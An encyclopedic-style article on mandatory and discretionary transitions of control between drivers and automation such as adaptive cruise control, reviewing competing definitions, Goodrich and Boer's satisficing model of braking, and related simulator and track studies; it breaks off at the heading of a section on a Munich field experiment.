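# Mandatory and discretionary transitions of control between humans and automation

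## What makes a transition of control mandatory or discretionary

A transition of control is the period in which control of a task passes, wholly or partly, between a human and a machine. Drivers make one whenever they switch cruise control on or off, and pilots go through one when an autopilot disconnects and they have to fly by hand. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, sort transitions by the reason for them. A mandatory transition must happen because whoever is in control can no longer handle the situation. A discretionary transition is not necessary, but happens because somebody judges another arrangement better. Some authors call this kind "optional" instead.

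The terms "mandatory" and "discretionary" come from Michael Goodrich and Erwin Boer, who studied driver assistance at Nissan's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the late 1990s. Later researchers kept the distinction but defined it differently, so the same button press by a driver can be a mandatory transition under one definition and a discretionary one under another.

Many transitions take place under supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The term comes from management, where a director assigns jobs, receives reports and adjusts the plan. A driver using adaptive cruise control (ACC) has a similar role. ACC holds a set speed and keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers and watches the road. If a car in the next lane seems about to squeeze in, the driver may switch ACC off because they expect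 it to react sharply. They then let a comfortable gap open up and switch ACC on again. Control of the car's speed has passed from ACC to the driver and back in perhaps half a minute, without anyone being in danger.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in calling this the trading of control, in which the human and the machine alternate responsibility for a function. When control is shared, both work on one function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) addresses the ongoing debate over which arrangement has the worse pitfalls in cars. Designers of systems that trade control must decide when control changes hands and which actor receives it. Inagaki adds that they must also settle who makes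 that decision. Goodrich and Boer's terms "mandatory" and "discretionary" instead describe why the change happens.

### Forced or afforded by the road

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, start from two driving examples. In the first, a driver is holding a safe but fast speed when traffic suddenly slows, and has to change from regulating speed to stop-and-go driving. This switch is mandatory because nature "forces" an actor to change its behaviour. In the second, a driver who has contentedly followed the same car for a long time decides to pass it. This switch is discretionary because nature "affords" another behaviour, which may be more desirable, and the actor decides whether to change. The actor, which Goodrich and Boer call a "principal agent", can be either the human operator or the automation.

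In both examples, the driver does all the driving and only switches from one skill to another. The distinction in its original sense therefore covers any change in what an actor is doing, and a transfer of control to another actor is a special case. This is because a driver who ends one skill, whether forced to or by choice, can follow it with any skill that suits the circumstances, including one that the automation performs.

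Slowing traffic "forces" a driver to act only relative to a standard of acceptable driving, since the driver could hold the same speed and hit the car in front. Goodrich and Boer make this precise with a model of "good enough" decision-making. In their account, the events that trigger a mandatory switch are conditions that the driver *perceives* as requiring one, and the driver can be mistaken.

The terms were already in use at the Nissan laboratory. In *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*, Boer and Hoedemaeker describe a driver who divides attention over a set of "mandatory and discretionary driving tasks". They do not define the terms, but in their model some of the discretion seems to come from how satisfied the driver is with the trip, so two drivers in the same traffic may see different options. A satisfied driver has no need to look for chances to overtake,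 while a dissatisfied driver with no better route available may consider overtaking and changing lanes.

Goodrich and Boer add a parallel pair of terms for how the human and the automation act on each other. When the human is in control, the automation can *suggest* a change by giving a warning or pointing out an alternative it computes to be better, or *force* a change by intervening or blocking the human's actions. When the automation is in control, the human can suggest a change by requesting a service or giving input, or force one by switching the automation off.

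"Forced" and "mandatory" can differ in meaning, although Goodrich and Boer do treat nature's demands as one instance of a more general pattern. A driver who switches ACC off on a dry, empty road for the pleasure of driving forces a change on the automation, but the transition is discretionary because nothing on the road requires it. When a car drifts towards a ditch and a lane-departure system sounds a warning, steering back is mandatory because there is no acceptable alternative, even though the warning is only a suggestion.

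### Automation that people start and automation that starts itself

Goodrich and Boer also classify automation by whether the human or the system starts it. The human starts *task automation* to hand over a skilled task and relieve a physical or mental burden, as with ordinary cruise control and ACC. *Response automation* starts itself and pre-empts the human's decision for safety or efficiency. Standard examples are collision warnings and automatic interventions.

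In an earlier article, *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2000) explain the difference in terms of purpose. They argue that task automation should safely promote comfort, while response automation should comfortably promote safety. Because response automation acts without the driver asking for it, they require the expected gain in safety to be large enough to justify reducing the driver's autonomy. With task automation, the difficulty is helping drivers notice when the system has reached its limits and respond in time.

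That difficulty follows from how task automation usually ends. Under "management by exception", which the 2003 article illustrates with cruise control, the automation runs until the human notices something unusual and terminates it. Under "management by consent", the automation has a limited job with a recognisable end, such as parking the car, and clearly indicates when it stops. A driver who freely chooses to start ACC is therefore obliged to recognise when it has to stop and to terminate it, possibly without any help from the system.

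Task automation tends to go with discretionary transitions and response automation with mandatory ones, since people mostly turn on cruise control by choice, while cars mostly brake by themselves when braking is necessary. But there are exceptions. A driver with a bad leg cramp who switches on ACC because the pedal has become too painful to hold is starting task automation out of near necessity.

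### From the road to the actors

The 2003 definitions are based on the environment. In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who were working on highly automated cars, based theirs on the actors instead. A transition is mandatory when the actor in control loses ability and can no longer control the situation, so another actor has to take over before things go wrong. It is discretionary when an actor wants control because it rates its own ability as more expedient or safer.

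Flemisch and colleagues credit this classification to a conference paper that Goodrich and Boer gave in Tokyo in 1999. The two labels probably owe more to that paper than the wording about an actor losing ability does, and that wording is best treated as Flemisch's own. The abstract of the 1999 paper, *Multiple mental models, automation strategies, and intelligent vehicle systems*, concerns drivers who switch between mental models, and the policies of management by exception and by consent. It does not mention an actor losing ability or use the words "mandatory" or "discretionary". The 2003 article, which the journal received in October 1999, the month of the Tokyo conference, defines both terms by what the environment forces or makes possible.

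The change in definition matters most when the driver's state changes but the road does not. If a driver falls asleep on a straight, empty motorway, a transition immediately becomes mandatory under the definition based on ability. Under the 2003 definition, one would have to count the driver's own fatigue as part of the "nature" that forces the transition, which is possible but strained. Ability in this sense also includes resources such as time. An excellent driver who has only a fraction of a second to brake lacks the ability to avoid the crash.

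Read strictly, Flemisch's formula for discretionary transitions also leaves out a case that Goodrich and Boer covered. The formula applies when an actor takes control because they rate their own ability as superior, but not when an actor gives control away for comfort. People often hand a task to a machine because they are bored with it or want to rest a foot, and Goodrich and Boer based their whole category of task automation on that motive.

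### Rules, wishes and six types

In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) give a third definition. They define a transition as optional when no requirement or decision rule calls for it and the driver simply prefers it. It is mandatory when the actor previously in control follows a rule or has to give up control. They summarize optional transitions as based on will, and mandatory ones as based on ability or rules.

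Rules can also make a transition mandatory. Lu and colleagues imagine a future motorway where automated vehicles travel in close convoy and drivers, however capable, must hand over to the automation before joining. Something similar already happens in the other direction with some traffic-jam assistants, which switch themselves off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. This transition is mandatory even if the assistant is working well at that moment.

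In *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, Lu and de Winter (2015) sorted transitions into four types using only two criteria: who initiates the change and who is in control after it. A driver who takes the wheel because driving is fun and a driver who takes it because the automation has failed therefore fell into the same type, since both start the transition and end up in control. The 2016 paper separates them by adding a third criterion, whether the transition is required.

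Three questions with two answers each give eight possible types, but Lu and colleagues count only six. They think present-day software cannot make an optional transition because it only follows rules that somebody built into it, though whether that is true of every machine is open to dispute.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Does it have to happen? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No | The driver switches off ACC on a quiet motorway |
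| Driver | Driver | Yes | The driver notices that the automation has failed without any warning |
| Driver | Automation | No | The driver switches on ACC on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Automation | Yes | The driver is having a heart attack, or must hand over to join a convoy |
| Automation | Driver | Yes | The system detects that it is about to exceed its limits and calls the driver back |
| Automation | Automation | Yes | The car brakes by itself when the driver fails to react to another vehicle |

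The scheme applies only to transitions that succeeded. Lu and colleagues classify transitions in retrospect to avoid arguments about who caused a failed attempt, so the scheme excludes requests that the other actor refused. Not every adjustment counts as a transition. A driver who lowers the ACC's set speed has changed the machine's instructions, but the machine remains in control of speed.

### Switching off cruise control in the rain

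One example shows how much the three definitions differ. A driver using ACC on the motorway switches it off when it starts to rain. The driver clearly started the transition and ended up in control, but whether the transition had to happen depends on details that a passenger might not see.

The three definitions are easiest to apply in extreme cases. If a driver takes over in a light drizzle because they feel more at ease working the pedals on a wet road, and ACC is still following the car ahead as well as before, the transition is discretionary for Goodrich and Boer and optional for Lu and colleagues. It also fits Flemisch's wording if the driver thinks the car is safer that way. If heavy rain instead makes the sensor lose the vehicle ahead and ACC begins to speed up towards it, the transition is mandatory under all three definitions, because the environment has forced a change, ACC can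 no longer follow the vehicle safely, and the driver has recognised this.

Suppose the driver takes over in heavy spray, wrongly believing that the sensor can no longer detect anything. Lu and colleagues describe a mandatory transition by the driver as one that begins when the driver "diagnoses" that the automation is unable to drive, which seems to let a mistaken diagnosis count. Goodrich and Boer rely on perceived conditions, which also suggests that the transition is mandatory. Flemisch and colleagues' criterion is whether the actor in control has actually lost ability. The automation has not, so by their criterion the transition is discretionary, and the driver has rated human ability above the machine's without good reason.

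The definitions split differently when a rule requires the transition. Suppose the driver works for a delivery firm that forbids cruise control on wet roads. ACC is coping and the driver would rather leave it on, but switches it off to comply. Lu and colleagues would call this mandatory. It fits neither of Flemisch's two categories, since nobody has lost ability or claimed to be better. Goodrich and Boer could say that the driver was forced, but the employer did the forcing, and their scheme includes only nature, the operator and the automation.

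The middle case is probably the most common. ACC still works, but it keeps the time gap that the driver chose in dry weather, and a wet road requires a longer one. By Flemisch's definition, a driver who takes over because they believe human judgement is safer here is making a discretionary transition, and Lu and colleagues would most likely agree. For Goodrich and Boer, the classification depends on what the driver finds acceptable. The transition is mandatory for a cautious driver who already finds the gap intolerable, but discretionary for a bolder driver who sees only an opportunity to improve on it.

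The best reading depends on the purpose. Someone predicting when drivers will press the button needs to know what drivers believe, whether or not it is true. A crash investigator asking whether control should have changed hands needs the facts about ability, because the transition was just as necessary even if the driver failed to notice that ACC could not detect what was ahead.

### Who starts a transition and whether it is required

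Who starts a transition and whether it is mandatory are separate questions, although people often start transitions at will and machines often start them out of need. Inagaki gives an aviation example of a mandatory transition started by people, though he uses it for another purpose and does not use the word "mandatory". The pilots of an airliner have programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01. An air traffic controller then tells them that they must land on Runway 19 because of extremely strong south winds. Runway 19 lacks the equipment for automatic landings, and the approach leads over mountains. The pilots would much prefer to leave the autopilot on, but they have no alternative to disengaging it and flying by hand.

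Designers who confuse whether a transition is mandatory with who starts it are likely to provide the wrong support. A good alarm is enough for mandatory transitions that the machine starts, but a machine that has failed without detecting the failure cannot raise an alarm, so the human has to notice and act. Lu and colleagues conclude that transitions started by the driver call for clear information about what the automation can and cannot do at the moment. They also warn against assuming that a freely chosen transition is harmless. A driver may hand over to the automation in snow, where it is less able than the driver, or take control when the automation is the better driver, for instance in a fast convoy with very short gaps.

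If the car suggests that it could take over and the driver agrees, Lu and colleagues count the driver as the initiator of the transition, because the driver made the decision.

Whether the new holder of control is likely to be ready for it depends on who started the transition. Lu and colleagues call a transition active when the actor that starts it also ends up in control, and passive when the other actor does. An actor that takes control is usually prepared for it. In a passive transition the new holder may be unprepared, so the actor previously in control needs to make sure that the other can cope, whether or not the transition was required. For example, a driver who switches on ACC in snow makes a discretionary transition that is also passive, because control passes to a machine that may not be able to handle the conditions.

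Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider the necessity of individual actions. They argue that in any situation there are things a human must do, may do, and must not do. A machine can compare these with what the human is actually doing. If the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing, a required action is missing, and this justifies the machine starting a transition that the driver would never have asked for. Their "must" and "may" resemble "mandatory" and "discretionary", but they apply to pressing the brake, whereas Goodrich and Boer's terms, as later authors use them, apply to who controls it.

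### The trouble with "takeover"

Much of the literature on automated driving blurs these distinctions by calling everything a takeover. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and identified 73 as the source of the confusion. Some authors use "take-over" for what the driver does, some for the whole transition, and some as a synonym for "handover", which should be its counterpart. An influential 2013 paper used "take-over time" for how much warning the car gives before a critical event, while a later international standard uses it for the time the driver needs to respond. The same standard uses "take-over mode" for something the car does. Maggi and colleagues point out that a researcher who followed the standard could write that the drivers' take-over time was ten seconds during the take-over mode, and readers would struggle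 to tell whether the car or the driver was taking over.

They resolve this by treating take-over and handover as two processes that run in parallel in every transition, with one actor giving up control of all or part of the task while the other takes it. They also add two roles, an Initiator that requests the transition and a Receiver that gets the request. The name "Receiver" can mislead, because the Receiver does not necessarily receive control. When a car calls its driver back, the driver is the Receiver and takes over. When a driver asks for the wheel, the car is the Receiver and has to hand over control. The Receiver may also decline, which Lu's retrospective scheme cannot record.

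The two accounts differ slightly on what counts as initiating a transition. If the car proposes a change and the driver accepts, Maggi and colleagues' definition seems to make the car the Initiator, because the request came from it, while Lu and colleagues name the driver. The clearer terminology is useful, but none of the four terms (take-over, handover, Initiator, Receiver) indicates whether the transition had to happen, which leaves Goodrich and Boer's question unanswered.

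### Ability, authority and responsibility

The need for a transition of control does not determine who may make it, so Flemisch and colleagues distinguish between ability, authority and responsibility. Ability is the skill and resources to perceive, decide and act well enough in the situation at hand. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do, and includes both the authority to exercise control and the authority to change who exercises it. An actor can have one without the other. For example, a car may have the authority to steer but not to start steering unless the driver asks. An actor with responsibility has a duty to deal with something and can be blamed if it goes badly.

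They propose an order among the three. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The first half is about fairness, since it makes little sense to blame somebody for an outcome they had no right to influence. The second half is about safety, which Flemisch and colleagues illustrate with a parent and a small child at a busy road. The child can walk but cannot judge the traffic, so letting the child decide when to cross would grant authority without the ability to use it. The parent therefore decides, and bears the blame if the crossing goes wrong.

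A mandatory transition in the ability sense becomes due when the second inequality is violated, that is, when an actor still has authority over a task but can no longer do it. Control must then move to an actor who can. In an ordinary discretionary transition, both actors are able to do the task and control moves within the limits, so these transitions are usually less dangerous. This stops being true when the actor with the authority to make the change misjudges the other's ability. Lu and de Winter accordingly say that whoever initiates a transition should know what the other actor is capable of at that moment. Goodrich and Boer similarly write that a transfer should require neither the operator nor the automation to work outside its limits.

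The ordering is hard to reconcile with a well-known principle of human-centred design that the human must always have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether this principle is right depends on the context, because human abilities are limited. A driver can understand a situation completely and still have too little time to act. They think it may then be unwise to hold the driver responsible merely because the designers gave the driver full authority.

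Designers sometimes knowingly break the ordering. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take control and brake in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver then had almost no ability to respond but kept the authority to override the braking. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency, which they accepted because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

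## Adaptive cruise control in Goodrich and Boer's model

Goodrich and Boer call a switch mandatory when the driver perceives that the situation requires one. To apply that definition, an engineer needs to know what drivers perceive and when they judge a switch necessary. Goodrich and Boer worked this out for speed control, then used the result to argue which parts of the task ACC should take over and which it should leave to the driver.

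### Three skills for managing speed

In Goodrich and Boer's model, drivers manage speed with three learned skills, using only one at a time. They hold a speed on an open road. When following another vehicle, they hold a gap, which they judge in seconds rather than metres. They brake to avoid a collision when something more drastic happens, such as emergency braking by the car ahead. Easing off the accelerator so the engine slows the car still counts as holding a gap, but pressing the brake pedal counts as avoiding a collision.

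ACC automates the first two skills. To describe the driver's remaining role, Goodrich and Boer separate acting from attending. A skill is "enabled" when it controls the pedals and "engaged" when it has the driver's attention, and either can happen without the other. People who drive a familiar road while thinking about something else are acting without attending. A driver using ACC should do the opposite, watching the gap as if following manually but keeping off the pedals. Pressing the brake switches ACC off until the driver turns it back on.

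### When a skill is good enough

A driver needs a way to judge whether the current skill still suits the situation. Goodrich and Boer's account of this judgment builds on "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon's decision-maker has an expectation of what a reasonable solution looks like and stops searching once an option meets it.

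Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, changed one thing. In Simon's version the bar is the same for every option, whereas in theirs each option is measured against its own drawbacks. They call the benefit of an option its accuracy, meaning how well it conforms to a standard or goal, and the cost its liability, meaning exposure to something undesirable. For a driver the goal is to get somewhere without wasting time, and the undesirable thing is mostly a crash. The satisficing set contains every pairing of a skill and a situation in which accuracy outweighs liability:

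S_b = {(u, θ) : μ_A(u, θ) ≥ b · μ_L(u, θ)}

Here u is the skill, θ is the situation as the driver perceives it, μ_A is accuracy and μ_L is liability. The number b is the weight given to liability, so a driver with a larger b tolerates less risk before giving up a skill.

For a fixed skill u, the formula gives S_b(u), the set of all situations in which u is good enough. The driver can keep using u while the current situation is in this set. When the situation leaves the set, the driver must make a mandatory switch to another skill that is good enough in the new situation.

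Any switch inside the set is discretionary, although there may be a good reason to make one. In the 1999 paper, one option dominates another if it has lower liability without losing accuracy, or higher accuracy without adding liability. For the driver stuck behind a slow car on an otherwise empty road, overtaking dominates following, but following is still good enough.

The test also works without comparing options. According to the paper, the best available option is sometimes still unacceptable. A switch can therefore be mandatory when no skill passes the test, such as when a car pulls out so close that neither following nor braking will prevent a collision.

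The sets for different skills overlap, so switching from one skill to another can be mandatory while switching back is discretionary. Suppose a driver has to stop following and brake because a car has cut in. When the gap grows enough for following to be acceptable again, the driver may go on braking for a while, because braking is still acceptable too. Similarly, a driver may switch ACC on at any time while the situation is within its limits, and must take over when the situation goes outside them.

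### Time headway and time to collision

Applying the formula to real traffic requires knowing which features of a situation drivers respond to. Goodrich, Boer and Inoue chose two in *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics* (1998), a technical report that the later article draws on. Let R be the distance to the vehicle ahead, v_A the driver's own speed and v_B the speed of the vehicle ahead.

Time headway, T_h = R / v_A, is the time the driver would need to reach the place where the vehicle ahead is now.

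Time to collision is T_c = R / (v_A − v_B). It is the time until the two vehicles touch if neither changes speed.

The calculations use the inverse of time to collision, 1/T_c = (v_A − v_B) / R, because time to collision becomes infinite when the two speeds are equal, while its inverse becomes zero. The inverse is positive when the gap is closing and negative when the vehicle ahead is pulling away.

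Two cases show why both quantities matter. A driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m behind another car. The time headway is 30 / 30 = 1 second, whatever the other car's speed.

| Speed of the car ahead | Time headway | Closing speed | Time to collision | Inverse time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 m/s | 1 s | 1 m/s | 30 s | 0.033 per second |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 10 m/s | 3 s | 0.333 per second |

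If the driver does nothing for one second, the gap to the faster car shrinks to 29 m, which leaves 29 seconds until contact. The gap to the slower car shrinks to 20 m, which leaves two seconds until contact and a headway of two thirds of a second. To match the speed of the car ahead and finish with a one-second headway again, the driver has to slow at about 0.5 m/s² behind the faster car, which takes little more than lifting off the accelerator, and at 5 m/s² behind the slower car, which is hard braking.

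Goodrich and his co-authors tie accuracy to inverse time to collision and liability to time headway. They reason that a driver who is barely closing on the car ahead is making good progress without immediate danger. A driver with a short headway is exposed to whatever the car ahead does next, even if their speeds currently match. In the example, both cases have the same headway and therefore the same liability, so they differ only in accuracy. If holding a gap is unacceptable behind the car at 29 m/s, it must also be unacceptable behind the car at 20 m/s. The reverse does not follow, and many drivers would willingly keep following the faster car.

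Measurements from a test track support the choice of variables, though they come from only four runs by a professional driver. Goodrich and colleagues found that after another car cut in, brake pressure had a correlation of 0.92 with inverse time to collision but only −0.22 with time headway. Headway mattered more for the gap the driver finally settled into. In one run, the driver first stopped closing on the other car and then settled at a headway of about 1.65 seconds.

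### Where drivers start to brake

The researchers used a driving simulator to estimate the boundary between following and braking. Ten people who did not know the purpose of the experiment steered along a three-lane highway with ordinary cruise control set to about 20 m/s (72 km/h). Occasionally, a car overtook them and cut in at a headway of 0.5, 1.25 or 2 seconds, with one of four relative speeds. The car held its speed for ten seconds and then drove away. Each time, the driver had to decide whether to leave cruise control on.

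Goodrich and colleagues then sorted moments from the trials into those when drivers began to brake and those that drivers evidently found acceptable, because they did not brake or had just released the pedal. The accuracy of a given closing rate is the share of acceptable moments with a faster closing rate, and the liability of a given headway is the share of braking moments with a longer headway. For example, if 60% of braking began at headways above one second, a one-second headway would have a liability of 0.6. The researchers fitted one smooth S-shaped curve to the accuracy values and another to the liability values, then drew the boundary where accuracy equals b times liability.

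The value of b affects both the model's total error and the kinds of errors it makes. At 0.53, chosen to minimize the worst kind of error, the model misclassified 13.25% of the samples. It predicted braking that did not happen in 8.37% of the samples and missed actual braking in 4.88%. At 0.20, the total error fell to 10.04%, but missed braking rose to 8.09%. The 2003 article reports that more than 85% of samples were classified correctly. A designer who wanted to know when drivers must take over would probably accept the higher total error at 0.53, since missing a need to brake is the more dangerous mistake.

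The line on the resulting graph is curved. With a longer headway, drivers tolerate a faster approach before they brake, so a single rule such as "brake when time to collision falls below four seconds" would not describe them well.

These results are less conclusive than they may seem. The researchers used the same samples to draw the curves, choose b and count the errors, so the 85% measures how well the model fits these drivers, not how well it would predict others. They also left one of the ten drivers out of the averaged curves. That driver had raced cars in Italy and presumably drove with one foot on each pedal, which made it hard to tell braking from normal driving.

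The experiment also measured braking, which does not always coincide with a transition of control. The researchers counted a driver as braking only when the brake pedal was down. A driver who switched cruise control off and let the engine slow the car had taken back control of speed, but they grouped this with leaving cruise control on. One participant often saw the other car coming and switched cruise control off before that car had moved across. The experiment therefore located the point at which people brake, although some of them had chosen to take over from the machine earlier.

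Drivers in the simulator also braked much longer than necessary, probably because the brakes were soft and they could not feel the car slowing. To see whether the results held in real vehicles, the researchers tested two professional drivers on a closed track. Each driver followed another car at an assigned speed until a chime rang, then dropped back to a natural distance as though the car ahead had just cut in. The researchers planned 24 combinations of speed and distance, with starting gaps from 5 to 40 m. The model classified the outcomes with one false alarm and no missed detections.

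That is a very good fit, but the researchers had drawn new curves and chosen a new b from the track data. The experiment therefore shows that a boundary of the same kind describes skilled drivers in real cars, but not that the simulator's boundary would have been right for them. The drivers on the track also controlled their own speed throughout, so they had no automation to take over from.

### Matching the machine's limits to the driver's skills

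The boundary matters for ACC because of what Goodrich and Boer call Hypothesis 1. They propose that drivers who are paying attention find it easiest to take over when the machine's limits coincide with the limits of some of their own skills. For ACC, the relevant skills are holding a speed and holding a gap:

S(ACC) = S(hold speed) ∪ S(hold gap)

The idea is that experienced drivers already know when to stop following and start braking, so if ACC reaches its limits at the same point, they don't need to learn anything new about the system. They can recognize that ACC has reached its limits from the same cue that would make them brake in manual driving, the rapidly approaching bumper of the car ahead.

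The two domains can relate to each other in four ways.

| What ACC can handle | Consequence for the driver |
|---|---|
| Only part of ordinary speed-holding and following | ACC does not do the job it is for, so it is of little use |
| Some ordinary situations but not others, plus some that call for braking | The driver has to learn unfamiliar limits or depend on a warning |
| All ordinary situations and some that call for braking | ACC seems more capable, but the driver has no practice in telling where its braking runs out |
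| Almost exactly the ordinary situations | The driver takes over when they would have braked anyway |

Goodrich and Boer object to an ACC that cannot handle ordinary following mainly because it does not achieve its purpose. The problem is greater than that, because the driver may get no natural cue to brake until after the ACC has failed. For example, its sensor may lose the car ahead on a bend where a human would find following easy, so nothing in the traffic would have prompted the driver to brake beforehand.

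An adaptive cruise control that can do some of the driver's emergency braking leaves the driver without a familiar boundary to go by, although the extra braking is safer in many individual situations. Drivers know from manual driving the point at which following ends and braking begins, but they have no comparable experience of when a machine's moderate braking stops being enough. Boer and Hoedemaeker raised the same concern in 1998, giving the need for hard braking as their example of a moment that drivers might fail to predict.

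The problem persisted in later systems. Pampel, Jamson and colleagues (2019) point out in *ACC design for safety and fuel efficiency* that many ACC systems do not perform emergency braking, but drivers tend to rely on them to do so and may then fail to brake in critical situations.

### Exception, consent and waiting for the warning

Who should end the automation also depends on whether the limits match. Under management by exception the driver ends it, and under management by consent the machine does. Goodrich and Boer took both policies from the human-factors researcher Nadine Sarter, and the choice between them follows from Hypothesis 1. If the machine's limits lie on a boundary that drivers already know, drivers can detect the exception themselves and management by exception is acceptable. Otherwise, the designer cannot count on drivers to detect it, and the machine has to convey its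 limits.

Goodrich and Boer see two remedies for a mismatched system. Drivers can learn the new boundary through training, or a warning system can detect it for them. Goodrich and Boer doubt that training would work for everyone, because drivers' backgrounds and abilities vary widely.

Training can go together with much better knowledge of a system's limitations. *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies on safety* (AAA Foundation, 2020) compared two groups of 39 people in a simulator with ACC. Both groups learned how to operate the system, but only one received detailed information about its limitations. That group scored 93% on a test before the drive, and the other scored 66%. Training does not explain the whole difference, because the researchers had assigned people to the groups based on their answers to a screening questionnaire. Recognising a limitation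 while driving at 100 km/h is also harder than knowing about it in a classroom.

A warning seems the more dependable remedy, and Goodrich and Boer think a carefully designed one could make any ACC safer, because perfectly matched limits are hard to achieve in practice. It could even train drivers by repeatedly showing them where the limit is. But if the warning sounds later than the point at which drivers would naturally brake, they may stop relying on their own judgement. Each time they hold back and the ACC handles the situation, they learn that their discomfort was not a reason to act. Goodrich and Boer call the result a "wait and see" strategy, in which the driver intervenes only once the automation is clearly going to fail, leaving less time for a mandatory transition.

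Their evidence comes from a simulator study that Nilsson published in 1995. It tested an ACC with limited active braking, which went beyond ordinary following but did not cover emergencies. Users had "too large" expectations of the system, and most waited for a warning before intervening. Some collided with other vehicles while ACC was on, and reduced alertness could not explain these collisions.

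The last finding helps Goodrich and Boer argue against the obvious explanation for such a crash, that the driver had stopped watching. If drivers were alert and still crashed, their expectations of the machine must have been wrong. Goodrich and Boer admit that people may be more alert in an experiment than on an ordinary commute.

Even so, the study is consistent with Hypothesis 1 but does not properly test it. The system had both a mismatched limit and a warning, and either could have taught drivers to wait. Separating the two would require a comparison with an ACC that left all active braking to the driver, which Goodrich and Boer do not report. Instead, they take the long commercial history of ordinary cruise control as a sign that people can detect its limits and intervene. That is weak evidence, because a product can sell well for decades and still contribute to some accidents. The limits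 of ordinary cruise control are also unusually obvious, since it does not react to other vehicles at all.

### A boundary that moves

Hypothesis 1 is harder to apply because drivers have different boundaries. The two professional drivers on the test track averaged headways of 1.47 and 2.01 seconds, and each kept roughly the same headway regardless of starting speed. An ACC with a fixed gap of 1.5 seconds would have suited the first driver but made the second uneasy.

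Drivers also differ in their goals. The related model by Boer and Hoedemaeker applies satisficing to a whole trip, weighing the benefits of speedy progress, pleasure and the "kick" of driving against the drawbacks of risk, workload, expense and breaches of social norms. Each driver gives these factors different weights.

Pampel and colleagues tested whether the boundary also moves for the same driver. They repeated the cut-in method with 16 people in a desktop simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person drove once without special instructions, once when told to drive safely and once when told to save fuel, and ten cars cut in on each drive. People braked at longer margins under both instructions than without any, although the researchers had expected fuel-savers to accept smaller safety margins to avoid braking. At very short headways the three boundaries were similar, which suggests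 that drivers kept a minimum margin whatever their goal.

The values of b were 0.50 for safe driving, 0.49 for saving fuel and 0.59 without instructions. The value of b cannot be compared on its own between experiments, or even between drives, because the researchers also fitted new accuracy and liability curves for each condition, and the boundary depends on both curves as well as b. So although a lower b should describe a driver who is less troubled by risk, the values alone don't show that drivers were less troubled by risk when told to drive safely than when given no instructions.

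Pampel and her colleagues conclude that the assumption of a constant natural boundary is "too simplified", and suggest that ACC could have separate modes for safe and economical driving. Their participants drove without ACC, so the study does not show whether people apply the same boundary when ACC keeps the gap. But it does show that the line between mandatory and discretionary transitions can move while the road and the driver stay the same. A gap that a driver finds acceptable but improvable on a normal trip may become unacceptable after a reminder to drive safely.

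### How ACC should slow the car

Goodrich and Boer's Hypothesis 2 is that drivers understand and prefer an ACC controller that behaves like a human driver when no takeover is needed. One reason is comfort, since the people in the car feel every change of speed. The other is that drivers need to know what normal operation feels like to tell when something is going wrong.

When a car cut in on the test track, professional drivers first eliminated the closing speed and then let the gap grow smoothly to their preferred headway. Automatic controllers that behaved differently drew complaints. In one run, the controller braked hard although the car was closing only slowly, which the test driver judged unacceptable. In other runs, the car braked, coasted and braked again, causing a surge that felt unnatural even though it was moderate.

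This evidence is more limited than the evidence about braking. In the first set of measurements, Goodrich and colleagues had ten automated runs that the test driver accepted, one that the driver rejected, and four manual runs for comparison. It still suggests a common source of discretionary transitions, since a driver who dislikes an ACC's jerky driving will switch it off even if it can avoid the car ahead.

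### Drivers who are not watching and machines that fail

Hypothesis 1 applies only if the driver is attending to the situation. Goodrich and Boer thought that ACC made this likely, because a driver who still has to steer cannot look away for long. They did not test the hypothesis with distracted or sleepy drivers. They acknowledged in a footnote that mandatory switches do not always happen when they should, because stress or fatigue can narrow a person's attention to a single task.

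Cars that also steer themselves have removed the safeguard that Goodrich and Boer relied on. According to Pampel and colleagues, drivers of such cars may neglect their duty to pay attention and, for example, turn round to passengers or drink coffee. A driver facing backwards cannot notice that the gap to the car ahead is shrinking, however well engineers have matched the system's limits to human skills.

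The other assumption is that ACC breakdowns are negligible, though Goodrich and Boer warn that designers cannot assume this in practice. ACC can become inadequate either because it breaks down or because the situation goes beyond what its designers intended. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2020) studies breakdowns in a simulator experiment in which ACC failed without any signal, and uses the results to test competing models of how quickly drivers brake. One of these models assumes that drivers predict what ACC will do.

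If that is right, the driver's knowledge of ACC can delay their response when it fails. Suppose the car ahead slows gently and a working ACC would easily cope. The driver sees no reason to intervene because the situation is well within the limits they have learned, and for a second or two a failed ACC looks just like one that is about to respond. The driver's own braking boundary still offers some protection, because the gap will eventually become intolerable. However, the transition is mandatory under Flemisch's definition from the moment ACC loses the ability to slow the car, whereas under Goodrich and Boer's it becomes mandatory only when the driver perceives the need. Nobody is controlling the gap between those two moments.

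## When drivers take control back from cruise control on the road

Goodrich and Boer measured where drivers start to brake, but not how often or why drivers take back control from a working ACC in ordinary traffic. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, studied this on the A99 freeway in Munich. Their results and those of other field studies suggest that drivers start most transitions themselves, usually without an emergency. It is much harder to establish how many of these transitions are discretionary, because when a driver takes over early, no one can observe whether ACC would have handled the situation.

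### The Munich experiment

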